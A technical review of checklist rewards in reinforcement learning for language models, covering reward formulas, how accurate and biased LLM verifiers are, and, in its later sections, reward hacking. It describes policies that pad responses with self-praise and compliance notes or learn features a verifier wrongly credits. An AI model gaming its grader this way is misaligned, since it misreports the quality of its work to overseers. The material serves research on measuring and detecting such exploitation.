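Sparse rewards were probably a minor problem for RIFL. Llama 4 Maverick already met every item on about half of AdvancedIF's prompts, so if the training prompts were of similar difficulty, an all-or-nothing reward would have given different scores to responses within most groups. If the policy favored easier items, that could explain why training with fractional rewards made little progress, but not why it made the policy worse on complex instructions. To get worse, the policy must have given up some requirements to meet others, which an averaged reward allows.

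Mehta and colleagues got better results on AdvancedIF with a fractional reward. Their small Qwen3 policy gained 8.4 points, more than any of RIFL's average gains, though it started from a lower score and trained on expert-written checklists.

Dash and colleagues' results don't contradict those of He and colleagues, because one study compares checklists with holistic judgments and the other compares ways of combining checklist grades. For combining yes/no grades, the evidence favors the all-or-nothing reward when the policy already succeeds fairly often, though only slightly outside RIFL. When the policy almost never succeeds, there is good reason to expect partial credit to work better.

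### Scaling down partial credit

A compromise is to keep partial credit but make it worth less than complete success. In the algorithm for their self-grading variant, Dash and colleagues set the reward to

R = 1 if s = 1, and R = βs if s < 1,

where s is the share of items met and β is a scale. Setting β to 1 gives the plain average, and setting it to 0 gives the all-or-nothing reward. They don't compare different values of β. RIFL's hybrid is the same formula with β = 0.5, since an incomplete response earns half its share of items and a complete one earns 1.

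In the six-item example, using β = 0.5 instead of the plain average lowers the advantage of a response that misses one item from 0.7 to about 0.03, and raises a complete response's advantage from 1.6 to 2.6. Training would then strongly reinforce complete responses and barely reinforce near misses.

The scale β matters only in groups that contain a complete success. In other groups, it multiplies every reward equally, which leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Even a tiny β therefore preserves the full training signal in these groups, where the all-or-nothing reward would give none. The drawback is that they also keep the full pull toward easy items and any noise in their grades.

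A scaled reward could be useful for ACE-RL, where a strict reward would require "Fully Met" on every item. If Qwen3-8B gave that grade to 40% of items independently, only 1% of responses with five-item checklists would qualify, and 72% of groups of 32 responses would have no qualifying response. The scaled reward would act like the plain average in those groups and put more emphasis on complete success in the others. Whether that emphasis is desirable depends on how reliably the verifier distinguishes "Fully Met" from "Partially Met", because that difference on a single item would decide which response gets the large bonus.

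Developers can also change the reward during training. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work on a policy that had almost no complete successes. In that work, the policy did better when training switched from partial to all-or-nothing rewards than when it used all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

Wen and colleagues limit partial credit item by item. Their method, ScopeIF, is for objective constraints, such as a word count for every paragraph, and a model with access to code measures how far the response misses each one. A constraint that the response violates gets a grade between 0 and 1 that decays exponentially with the size of the violation. If a response fully meets m of K constraints, its reward is

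R = (m + average grade of the violated constraints) / K.

The total partial credit for violated constraints is always less than the credit for one fully met constraint. Wen and colleagues designed the formula this way because several partial successes can outweigh a full one in a plain average of graded scores. They report that ScopeIF outperforms earlier methods and reward designs, particularly on constraints that apply to specific parts of a response.

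The ScopeIF formula would also work with ACE-RL's grades, but it would reverse some rankings. A story graded 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has a plain average of 0.7, higher than the 0.6 for one graded 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Under the formula, the first story's reward is 0.5 and the second's is still 0.6. The reversed ranking makes sense for word limits and banned words, but it's much more doubtful for stories, because many readers would prefer one with a slightly predictable ending and two other small weaknesses to one that ignores two of their requests.

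## How accurate, consistent and biased verifiers are

Every reward formula starts from the verifier's grades on individual checklist items. Whether the formula should average these grades, weight them or require full marks on every item depends on how often the grades are wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern.

### Accuracy, consistency and bias

Suppose an editor grades the story about Daniel and Rose on ten yes/no items, and the verifier gives the same answer on eight. Its accuracy, measured against the editor, is 80%. If the verifier grades the item about the ending five times with the same prompt and answers yes three times and no twice, it is inconsistent, which we can tell without knowing the right answer. A verifier is biased if its errors tend to go in one direction. For example, if it disagrees with the editor on 100 items across many stories and said yes on 95 of them, it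 is too lenient.

A grade g can be written as

g = t + b + e,

where t is the grade the response deserves, b is the verifier's bias on that item for that response, and e is a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the verifier grades n times and the random errors are independent, the average grade has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n. With b = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, the typical error falls from 0.36 for one grading to 0.21 for 25. No number of gradings can bring it below 0.2.

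Majority voting on yes/no items has the same limit, and it can also lower accuracy. If the verifier is right 70% of the time on an item, the majority of three votes is right 78% of the time. If the verifier is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three votes is right 35% of the time, and the majority of 25 votes only 15%.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* gives an example in which an LLM judge scored two responses to the instruction to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. One was a correct translation and the other was a garbled mix of several languages. When the model judged each response as a whole, from 0 to 100, both averaged 100.0 over 25 samples, so more sampling would not have separated them. With a checklist, the same model gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled text 0.0.

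GRPO removes any bias that adds the same amount to every response in a group, so the harmful biases are those that depend on a response's content. For example, a verifier that accepts any surprise as an ironic reversal rewards stories with surprises that aren't ironic.

### Training a verifier on experts' labels

For RIFL, He and colleagues trained their own verifier instead of prompting an existing model. Experts judged whether a response met each checklist item and wrote a short justification. The researchers first trained Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these judgments on about 5,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, with the verifier writing its own justifications and earning a reward equal to the share of its yes/no answers that matched the experts'. A program can compute this reward exactly, so no other LLM had to grade the verifier's answers during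 training.

The researchers then compared several verifiers with experts' labels that they had held out from training. The task was instruction following, with yes/no items.

| Verifier | F1 against experts |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 0.515 |
| After supervised training | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.728 |
| o3-mini | 0.723 |

After training, the verifier matched o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Both training stages helped, with the first accounting for about two thirds of the gain. But an F1 score of 0.728 is far from perfect agreement with the experts, even though those who labeled the test data came from the same supplier as those who labeled the training data. The F1 scores also don't show whether the remaining errors are mostly too lenient or too strict. The training reward could encourage leniency, because a verifier that always answers yes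 gets a reward of 0.8 if experts mark 80% of items as met.

o3-mini is also the judge that scores AdvancedIF, including the comparison of all-or-nothing and fractional rewards. Some of its errors affect every policy alike and cancel out in a comparison. Still, differences of a point or two on that benchmark deserve little weight.

### Agreement in medicine and science

The widest comparison of verifiers comes from Scale AI's *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and various models graded the answers on yes/no items. The paper compares each model's grades with the majority vote of a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The figures below are percentages of all judgments, so the three for each subject add up to 100, apart from rounding.

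| Verifier | Agreement: medicine | Agreement: science | False credit: medicine | False credit: science | Wrong rejection: medicine | Wrong rejection: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
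| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Every verifier wrongly accepted more items than it wrongly rejected. This doesn't show that all of them are lenient, because a verifier has more chances to wrongly accept items when most are unmet. The researchers' other results suggest that roughly 30% of the medical items were truly met for this policy. At 30%, GPT-OSS-120B would have wrongly accepted about 7% of unmet items and wrongly rejected about 11% of met ones, making it slightly strict. Qwen3-30B-A3B would have wrongly accepted 53% of unmet items and wrongly rejected only 3% of met ones. A verifier that rejected everything would have agreed with the panel 70% of the time, more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B did.

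Such leniency weakens the training signal even when it affects all responses equally. Under the same 30% assumption, when a response goes from failing an item to meeting it, its grade rises by an average of 0.82 with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier but only 0.44 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The rest of the possible gain is credit that the verifiers already give to responses that fail the item.

Mahmoud and colleagues used macro-F1 to check the panel, which is not ground truth, against medical and science experts on about 3,200 items in each subject.

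| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |

Measured against the experts' labels, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel's members, so this test gives little reason to assume that the panel is right when it disagrees with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini did worse on both tests, but it trailed GPT-OSS-120B by only four to six points against the experts' labels, compared with nine to sixteen points against the panel's grades. Part of that difference comes from the tests' different measures, and the experts had graded responses from older GPT-4 models.

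The panel's members agreed with one another on 95–97% of items, but their macro-F1 scores against human judgments were near 80. This suggests that strong models share some readings of an item that experts don't. But the experts may also disagree among themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues note that scores around 80 are in the range of human agreement on comparable benchmarks.

Verifiers can look much less accurate when their judgments are checked by code rather than by a panel of language models. On constraints that code can check, Dash and colleagues found that both GPT-OSS models marked about 28% of unmet items as met, four times the estimate above for medicine. A panel may make the same mistakes as the verifier, such as miscounting words, and the comparison then counts those mistakes as agreement. The two studies also used different policies and kinds of items, so shared mistakes are only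 one possible explanation for the gap.

### Item-by-item tests on instruction following

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on constraints that require judgment, such as those on meaning or on business and legal requirements. Two experts gave yes/no labels for single constraints on 250 responses. The model's agreement with one expert was 0.82, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94. The paper concludes that GPT-4o-mini is highly reliable for this purpose, but Mahmoud and colleagues chose the same model as their example of a weak verifier. Both descriptions can be reasonable, because an evaluation needs grades that are right on average across fixed responses, whereas a policy in training produces new responses and shifts toward those the grader wrongly accepts.

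*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints in long conversations, used a method that took less work to get trusted labels. It paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash write two answers to each pair, one told to satisfy the constraint and one told to violate it. After a subset was inspected by hand, four open-weight judges were tested on all the answers. This method can produce a large test with little effort, but the test is probably too easy, because a model told to violate a word limit tends to miss it by a lot, while a policy in training produces many near misses.

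*MCJudgeBench* (2026) is the closest match to ACE-RL's grading, since it labels each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no". It builds on instructions from InFoBench and ComplexBench, which combine several constraints. Its main finding is that a judge's overall score can hide large differences between types of constraint. Those differences matter more than the overall score for a checklist reward, because a verifier that is excellent at judging format and poor at judging endings pushes the policy mostly toward good formatting.

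Chen and colleagues report no accuracy for Qwen3-8B, ACE-RL's verifier, in the main text or the appendices. The nearest published figure may be the 61.9–67.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of the same generation that has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time. That figure is worrying, but it comes from yes/no items on medicine and science, which often take specialist knowledge to check and are harder to judge than whether a couple in a story is short of money.

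High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee a useful reward. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tested its checklist scores on RewardBench, where a grader has to pick the better of two responses. The checklist scores were correct 80.7% of the time on hard chat prompts and 88.5% on reasoning, compared with 89.9% and 98.1% for Skywork, a conventional reward model. Yet training with the checklist scores improved instruction following more than training with Skywork did. Many of the preferences in RewardBench depend on qualities other than instruction following.

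### Grading the same response again

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models three times each on identical prompts. In the simplest task, the model read a news article and a summary and answered yes or no to whether they were consistent. In one example, the article describes a white whale off Australia, while the summary reports its capture off the Western Isles. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8.

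Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.33 for consistency, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.63, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.79. All three scored lower when they judged which of two chatbots handled a conversation better. Neither task used a checklist. Qwen3-32B was again the most consistent in the chatbot comparisons, at 0.56, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Many of those comparisons were probably close calls, since agreement among people was only 0.48.

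The researchers also compared the summary verdicts with human labels. The scores below are balanced accuracies, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Model | Single run | Majority of three | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Majority voting over three runs raised all three models' scores by one to three points. If Qwen3-32B's errors had been independent from run to run, and equally likely on every summary, the majority vote would have scored about 89. It scored 80.6, so the model repeated most of its errors across runs. Voting with a consistent verifier therefore takes three times the compute and corrects few errors.

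Turning off sampling makes a model give its most likely answer every time, so its judgments are perfectly consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this hurts accuracy, but the drops from a single sampled run are small, about the size of the variation between runs. It is safer to conclude that turning off sampling hides the inconsistency without correcting errors, and gives up the gain from voting.

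A study of space-mission design illustrates how easily consistency can pass for accuracy. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 20 of GPT-5's solutions five times each. The reliability of a single grading, measured by an intraclass correlation, was 0.748, and that of the five-run average was 0.937. The second number follows from the first by a standard formula:

5 × 0.748 / (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 0.937.

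It would be just as high if Gemini consistently overrated solutions whose analysis looked impressive. The calculation does show that averaging greatly reduces random error, although with only 20 solutions, the single-run figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.87.

Two studies trained policies with different numbers of scores per checklist item. The RLCF study compared 3, 5 and 10 scores per item with its usual 25. Grading the training data took 32 hours with 3 scores, 40 with 5, 72 with 10 and 92 with 25. The trained policies did about equally well on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, those trained with fewer than 25 scores improved less consistently and got clearly worse on constraints about content and situation. The study suggests that a noisy score is usually enough, but that difficult or ambiguous constraints need a steadier one. Items about a story's ending are difficult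 or ambiguous in this way. However, RLCF's filtering of response pairs already removes many of the close calls that noise could reverse. GRPO has no such filter, so ACE-RL may need more scores per item than these results suggest.

Dash and colleagues used the policy as its own verifier, with added safeguards, and raised the number of yes/no votes per item from 3 to 8. The policy's IFEval score rose from 76.27 to 77.02, which is well within the benchmark's sampling error. The extra votes also changed how strict the grading was. An item passed if at least 75% of its votes were yes, so it needed all three with three votes but only six with eight. If each vote has an 80% chance of being yes, the item passes 51% of the time with three votes and 80% of the time with eight. The small gain could come from less noise, more lenient grading of good responses, or chance.

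### Item order and grading items together

When a verifier grades a whole checklist in one call, as ACE-RL's probably does, its earlier judgments may influence later ones. Mahmoud and colleagues also graded whole checklists in one call, and they tested for this effect by regrading the medical items one at a time. Agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points. Grading the whole checklist at once therefore seems about as accurate as grading items separately, at least for yes/no items in medicine.

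However, agreement doesn't show how errors are distributed across responses. Imagine two verifiers that each grade ten responses on ten items and wrongly accept ten items in total, so both are 90% accurate. The first makes one error on every response, so each reward is 0.1 too high, and GRPO removes the error when it subtracts the group's average reward. The second makes all ten errors on one response, which gets a perfect score despite failing every item. If grading items together concentrates errors on fewer responses, the reward gets worse while the agreement figure stays the same.

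Item order raises a similar problem. A judge might grade a story's other items more generously when its strongest item comes first than when the list is reversed. *MCJudgeBench* includes controlled changes that should not affect the correct label, and it reports that judges' reliability varies with the kind of change and the number of constraints. Chen and colleagues report no test of item order for ACE-RL, but it would be easy to shuffle each checklist and grade the same responses again. It would also be easy to shuffle the items for every response during training, which would turn an order effect from a bias into random noise that largely averages out over many groups.

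### What false credits have in common

Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 false credits from four training runs in medicine and science. A false credit is a yes/no item that the verifier newly accepted but all three members of the reference panel rejected. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the item and the graders' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the verifier had failed. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into categories.

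The table adds an invented example of each kind for the O. Henry story.

| What the verifier accepted | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One part of a requirement with several parts | 32.9% | The item asks for a reversal that follows from the plot, but the reversal comes from nowhere |
| Fewer elements than the item requires | 3.1% | The item asks for three early clues, and the story has one |
| A claim that the response only implies | 17.9% | The item asks the story to state why Rose hid her job, and readers have to guess |
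| A claim without its required reason or qualifier | 16.6% | The item asks why the dinner matters to the couple, and the story says only that it does |
| A related idea instead of the required one | 8.3% | An ordinary coincidence passes as an ironic reversal |
| Anything on the right topic | 21.1% | The item asks for money troubles that drive the plot, and the story mentions an unpaid bill |

The first two rows, compound items that the response met in part, make up 36.0% of the total. The next two, in which the verifier treated unstated content as stated, make up 34.6%. The last two, imprecise matches, make up 29.4%.

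All of these errors go in the same direction, by definition, and all involve a response that contains something resembling what the item asked for. This suggests that the verifier often checks whether a response addresses an item but pays too little attention to whether the response satisfies it. Clearer grading instructions might not help much. The verifier was already instructed to answer yes only if the response met every part of an item, and missing parts were still the most common problem. The prompt made an exception for lists introduced by words such as "including", which may account for some disputed cases.

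GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training or between subjects. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of fundamental limits in checklist grading rather than one model's blind spots. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because both verifiers came from OpenAI, as did the two models that described and sorted the errors. The prompt also required every description to begin with "The verifier failed because it", so the models could not report that the verifier was right and the panel too strict. People would have to classify a sample of the cases to show how much of the pattern comes from the labeling.

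### Whether a middle grade would absorb some of these errors

Many of these false credits arise because the verifier must answer yes or no about a requirement that is only partly met. ACE-RL also allows "Partially Met", which may well be the right grade for a reversal that comes from nowhere. If the verifier used this grade correctly on every partly met compound item, 36.0% of the false credits would disappear, or about 53% if claims missing their required reason or qualifier also count as partly met. Even if the verifier still chose "Fully Met" for a partly met item, the error would be 0.5 instead of 1.

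A middle grade could also create false credit. A story that merely mentions an unpaid bill deserves a 0 on the item about money troubles driving the plot, but a verifier could easily grade it "Partially Met". In medicine, if we again assume that 70% of items are unmet, GPT-OSS-120B gives about 5 false credits and correctly rejects about 65 items per 100 judgments. Suppose a middle grade removed half of the false credits, or 2.4 points of undeserved reward. Giving an undeserved 0.5 to just 5 of the 65 items that the verifier used to reject would add 2.5 points and cancel the benefit.

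Nobody appears to have tested which effect is larger. Mahmoud and colleagues used yes/no grades throughout. A direct test would be to regrade their 53,447 cases, along with a sample of correct rejections, on a three-level scale. Researchers could also use the existing "partial" labels in *MCJudgeBench* to measure how often a judge grades a partly met constraint as "yes" and an unmet one as "partial". Splitting compound items into separate questions might remove many of the same errors without a middle grade, though it would also give those requirements more weight in the average.

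### Length

Some evidence suggests that verifiers favor longer responses, but it doesn't isolate the verifier's effect. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy's responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B. In the science runs, they grew to 2.4 and 1.6 times, respectively. For a given prompt over the course of training, longer responses tended to meet more of the items that ask for particular content, but the researchers found no such link for items that ask a response to avoid something.

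Even a perfectly accurate verifier could produce this pattern, because longer answers have more room for the facts that a checklist asks for and would therefore earn higher grades. If the weaker verifier gave extra credit for length, that would explain the greater growth under it, but the two verifiers differ in many other ways. To isolate a bias, researchers would have to pad responses with sentences that don't affect any checklist item and see whether the grades rise.

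RLCF's results also give indirect evidence about length, from judges that compare whole responses. Checklist training raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval by 2.7 points, but by only 0.9 after a correction for length, so most of that gain may reflect longer answers. On Arena-Hard, however, the gain rose from 3.3 to 5.6 points after a correction for length and formatting.

ACE-RL's separate length reward limits the problem only loosely, because its penalty is so mild.

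### Favoring one's own model family

A verifier might also favor responses that resemble its own, which would matter most when the policy and the verifier belong to the same model family. One reason to expect this, from Dash and colleagues, is that a model may be most overconfident when grading the responses that are easiest for it to write, because writing and grading draw on the same learned tendencies. A verifier can therefore look well calibrated on a general test set and still grade its own output too generously.

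Hardly any direct evidence shows whether verifiers in checklist grading favor responses from their own model family. The most lenient verifier in Scale AI's comparison, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was grading a Qwen policy, which is consistent with such favoritism. But the comparison included no responses from other families, so the model may be equally lenient with those. *SEQUOR* comes closer to testing this, since GPT-OSS-120B was one of its judges and GPT-5.2 wrote half of the answers. However, its published accuracies are averaged over the two models that wrote the answers, which would hide any favoritism.

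A proper test of whether verifiers favor their own model family would have models from several families grade one another's responses and compare all the grades with human labels. Without the labels, higher grades for a verifier's own family could simply reflect better responses. ACE-RL needs such a test more than most methods because its five policies, its verifier, the model that wrote its checklists and the judge for Arena-Write are all Qwen models.

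### Verifiers no stronger than the policy

If verifiers favor output like their own, a policy graded by a copy of itself should improve little. As predicted, Dash and colleagues' policy gained nothing on IFEval from its own yes/no grades, but ACE-RL's self-graded policy improved from 72.4 to 81.8 on WritingBench.

Dash and colleagues' starting model had received extra training in math and code and already did well on MATH500, so low general ability doesn't seem to explain the failure. The model may still have been poor at judging whether a response met a constraint, which is a different skill.

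The choice of benchmark may explain more, because scores from WritingBench's critic model seem to rise more easily than scores from IFEval's exact rules. The policy trained on Qwen3-4B's holistic scores, without a checklist, still reached 78.2, so more than half of the gain from self-grading didn't depend on checklist grades.

ACE-RL's length reward would also have given the policy some accurate feedback even if the verifier had been useless. But it can't explain all of the improvement, because the self-graded policy gained 8.1 points on WritingBench's style criteria, where the critic's preferences matter most, compared with 9.2 points on length.

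In a third case, RIFL, the verifier and the policy both started as Llama 4 Maverick, so the verifier began no stronger than the policy. After the verifier was trained on experts' labels, its rewards raised the policy's average on AdvancedIF by 6.7 points. The labels gave the verifier information that the policy didn't have, which may matter more than the size of either model. But the 6.7-point gain also depends on a language model's grading, and the policy barely improved on IFEval.

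## How a policy learns to exploit the verifier

In early training runs for RIFL, the policy's responses began to include praise for their own compliance. He et al. give an example in which a teacher asks for up to five jokes about the numbers 1 to 10 for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The policy writes five jokes and follows each one with a note listing requirements that it meets. It then says that the whole set fits the request, revises one joke and prints the set again. The example ends partway through a fourth copy of the set.

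The notes are useless to a teacher, but they give the verifier a ready-made answer to each checklist item. They may be especially effective under RIFL's all-or-nothing reward, where one doubtful item can determine the whole reward.

In another example, a user asks for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation points. A policy trained with the original Llama 4 Maverick as its verifier counts its own exclamation points in the response, announces that it is reducing them, and rewrites the invitation several times. A second policy, trained with the verifier fine-tuned on experts' labels, writes one invitation without commentary. He et al. present this as a sign that the fine-tuned verifier is harder to exploit, but the second policy's invitation contains ten exclamation points, twice the limit. In this example, training with the better verifier removed the commentary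 but didn't get the policy to follow the instruction. The paper doesn't report how often either behavior occurred.

### How a rare error becomes a common one

A policy can learn to exploit the verifier without any information about how the verifier works. A few of its responses happen to get higher grades than they should, and GRPO reinforces them, including whatever caused the grading error. The next batch contains more of it and gets more undeserved grades.

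Suppose the verifier checks whether stories end with an ironic reversal. At first, 30% of the stories have one, and the verifier accepts them all. Another 2% have no reversal, but the narrator remarks on how ironic everything turned out, and the verifier accepts 90% of these. It also accepts 5% of the remaining 68%. In total, it wrongly accepts 5.2% of the stories, so its accuracy is about 95%.

If training raises the share of stories with the narrator's remark from 2% to 50%, while the share with real reversals stays at 30%, the verifier gives false credit to 46% of the stories. Its accuracy is then 54%, although the verifier hasn't changed. An error rate measured before training therefore understates the rate during training whenever the errors depend on something the policy can learn to write.

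Random errors, which no feature of the response causes, don't grow like this. The growth slows once most stories in a group contain the remark, because the remark no longer raises a story's score above the group average. But by then, little in the training will remove it.

### Measuring exploitation during training

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked this process in medicine and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science prompts, using the weighted share of yes/no items met as the reward. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, with otherwise identical settings.

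Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 held-out prompts in its subject. The training verifier graded the answers, and so did their three-model reference panel, which had no influence on training. The researchers then asked how much of the credit that the policy had gained since the last checkpoint was undeserved. They call this the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate at t = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N).

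The sums run over every item for every held-out prompt, and w is the item's weight. N is 1 if the verifier accepts the item at checkpoint t but rejected it at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel judges reject the item at checkpoint t, and 0 otherwise.

Here is an invented example with four items.

| Item | Weight | Verifier at step 100 | Verifier at step 125 | Panel judges accepting at step 125 | Status at step 125 |
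|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 | New credit |
| B | 3 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 | New credit, incorrect |
| C | 2 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 | New credit |
| D | 4 | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 | Not new |

The new credits have a total weight of 10, and the incorrect one has a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 30%. Item C doesn't count as incorrect because one panel judge accepted it. Item D is a false credit that the policy still receives, but the rate excludes it because it isn't new.

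The rate rose steadily with the weak verifier but showed no upward trend with the strong one.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

An exploitation rate above zero doesn't prove that the policy has learned to exploit the verifier, because any imperfect verifier gives some new credit by mistake. The verifiers' error rates before training give a rough baseline. If 30% of the medical items were truly met, about 15% of the credit from GPT-OSS-120B and 31% of the credit from GPT-4o-mini was false before training. The strong verifier's exploitation rate in medicine stayed close to its baseline, so ordinary errors could explain most of it. The weak verifier's rate ended at about twice its baseline. The comparison is loose, since the baseline covers all credit,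 not just new credit, and uses the panel's majority vote.

The exploitation rate can also rise without any increase in the number of false credits. If 39 of a policy's 100 new credits are false, the rate is 39%. If it later gains 60 and 39 are false, the rate is 65%, although only the number of genuine gains has fallen. The rewards suggest that this explains part of the rise. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the reward computed from the panel's grades rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. The training verifier's reward was highest at or near the end. The policy made real progress first, and after that it mostly learned to earn false credit.

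Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because they count a credit as incorrect only when every judge on the panel rejects it. The rates are lower bounds only if the panel is right when it is unanimous. Its grades match experts' grades imperfectly, so experts would probably have accepted some of the credits it unanimously rejected.

The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with checklists written by physicians. GPT-4.1 did the grading.

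| Training step | GPT-4o-mini as verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

After 50 steps, the two policies were equally good. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper says 25%, but its table gives 19%). The other policy improved until step 350 and then stayed roughly level. A short trial run could therefore have suggested that the weak verifier, which is cheaper, was just as good.

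The decline is small and each setting had only one run, but all five checkpoints after the peak scored below it, which makes chance a less likely explanation. At step 450, the policy trained with the weak verifier still scored well above where it started. In this case, exploitation wasted the later training and undid some of the earlier progress, but training was still worthwhile overall.

Larger policies earned higher grades from the panel but exploited the verifier just as much. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier in medicine, the exploitation rate (the share of false credit among a policy's new gains) also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for Qwen2.5 policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

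### Adding a known bias to the judge

A real verifier has many flaws at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a flaw of their own. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

R = clean score + 0.5 × b,

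where the clean score comes from an ordinary checklist judge, and b is 1 if a second judge detects a particular feature in the response and 0 otherwise. Because the two parts are separate, the researchers can see whether the total rises through better responses or through the feature.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. Each run rewarded one of four features: particular words (lexical bias), a particular structure (format bias), self-praise, or a blessing (tone bias). Training prompts came from either VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, or HealthBench.

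Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had each passed a threshold. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the step that came up most often. The table shows the results on VerInstruct, with the full range of steps in parentheses. IFBench scores are percentages.

| Added bias | Start of exploitation | IFBench after training |
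|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3 |
| Lexical | Step 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
| Format | Step 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |

The policy scored 31.7 on IFBench before training. Training without an added bias raised the score slightly, while training with any of the three exploited biases lowered it. IFBench has only about 300 prompts, so each score has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. The drop from self-praise is clear, but the drops from the other two biases are less certain.

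The policy trained on HealthBench fared similarly. Its score on that benchmark rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without an added bias, but only to 44.4 with the lexical bias and 43.2 with the tone bias. With the self-praise bias, it fell to 36.1.

A benchmark scored by a language model can fail to show this damage. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of responses, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5 and the policy trained without a bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may reward some of the same patterns.

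#### Why the policy finds some biases sooner

Wang and colleagues argue that a policy finds a verifier's bias sooner if the feature it rewards tends to appear in good responses, because ordinary training makes everything in those responses more common. If the feature tends to appear in bad responses, ordinary training makes it less common, and the extra reward from the bias has to overcome that.

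They measured this with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of the feature in successful responses (those with a clean score above 0.5) by its odds in unsuccessful ones. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses. In the first 60 steps on VerInstruct, the ratio was 1.09 for the lexical bias, 0.86 for the format bias and 0.53 for self-praise. The policy found them in the same order. A ratio of 0.53 could mean that 5% of unsuccessful responses praised themselves but only 2.7% of successful ones did.

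Of the three biases it exploited on HealthBench, the policy also found those with higher ratios earlier: the tone bias at step 68 (ratio 1.02), the lexical bias at step 91 (0.91) and self-praise at step 460 (0.57).

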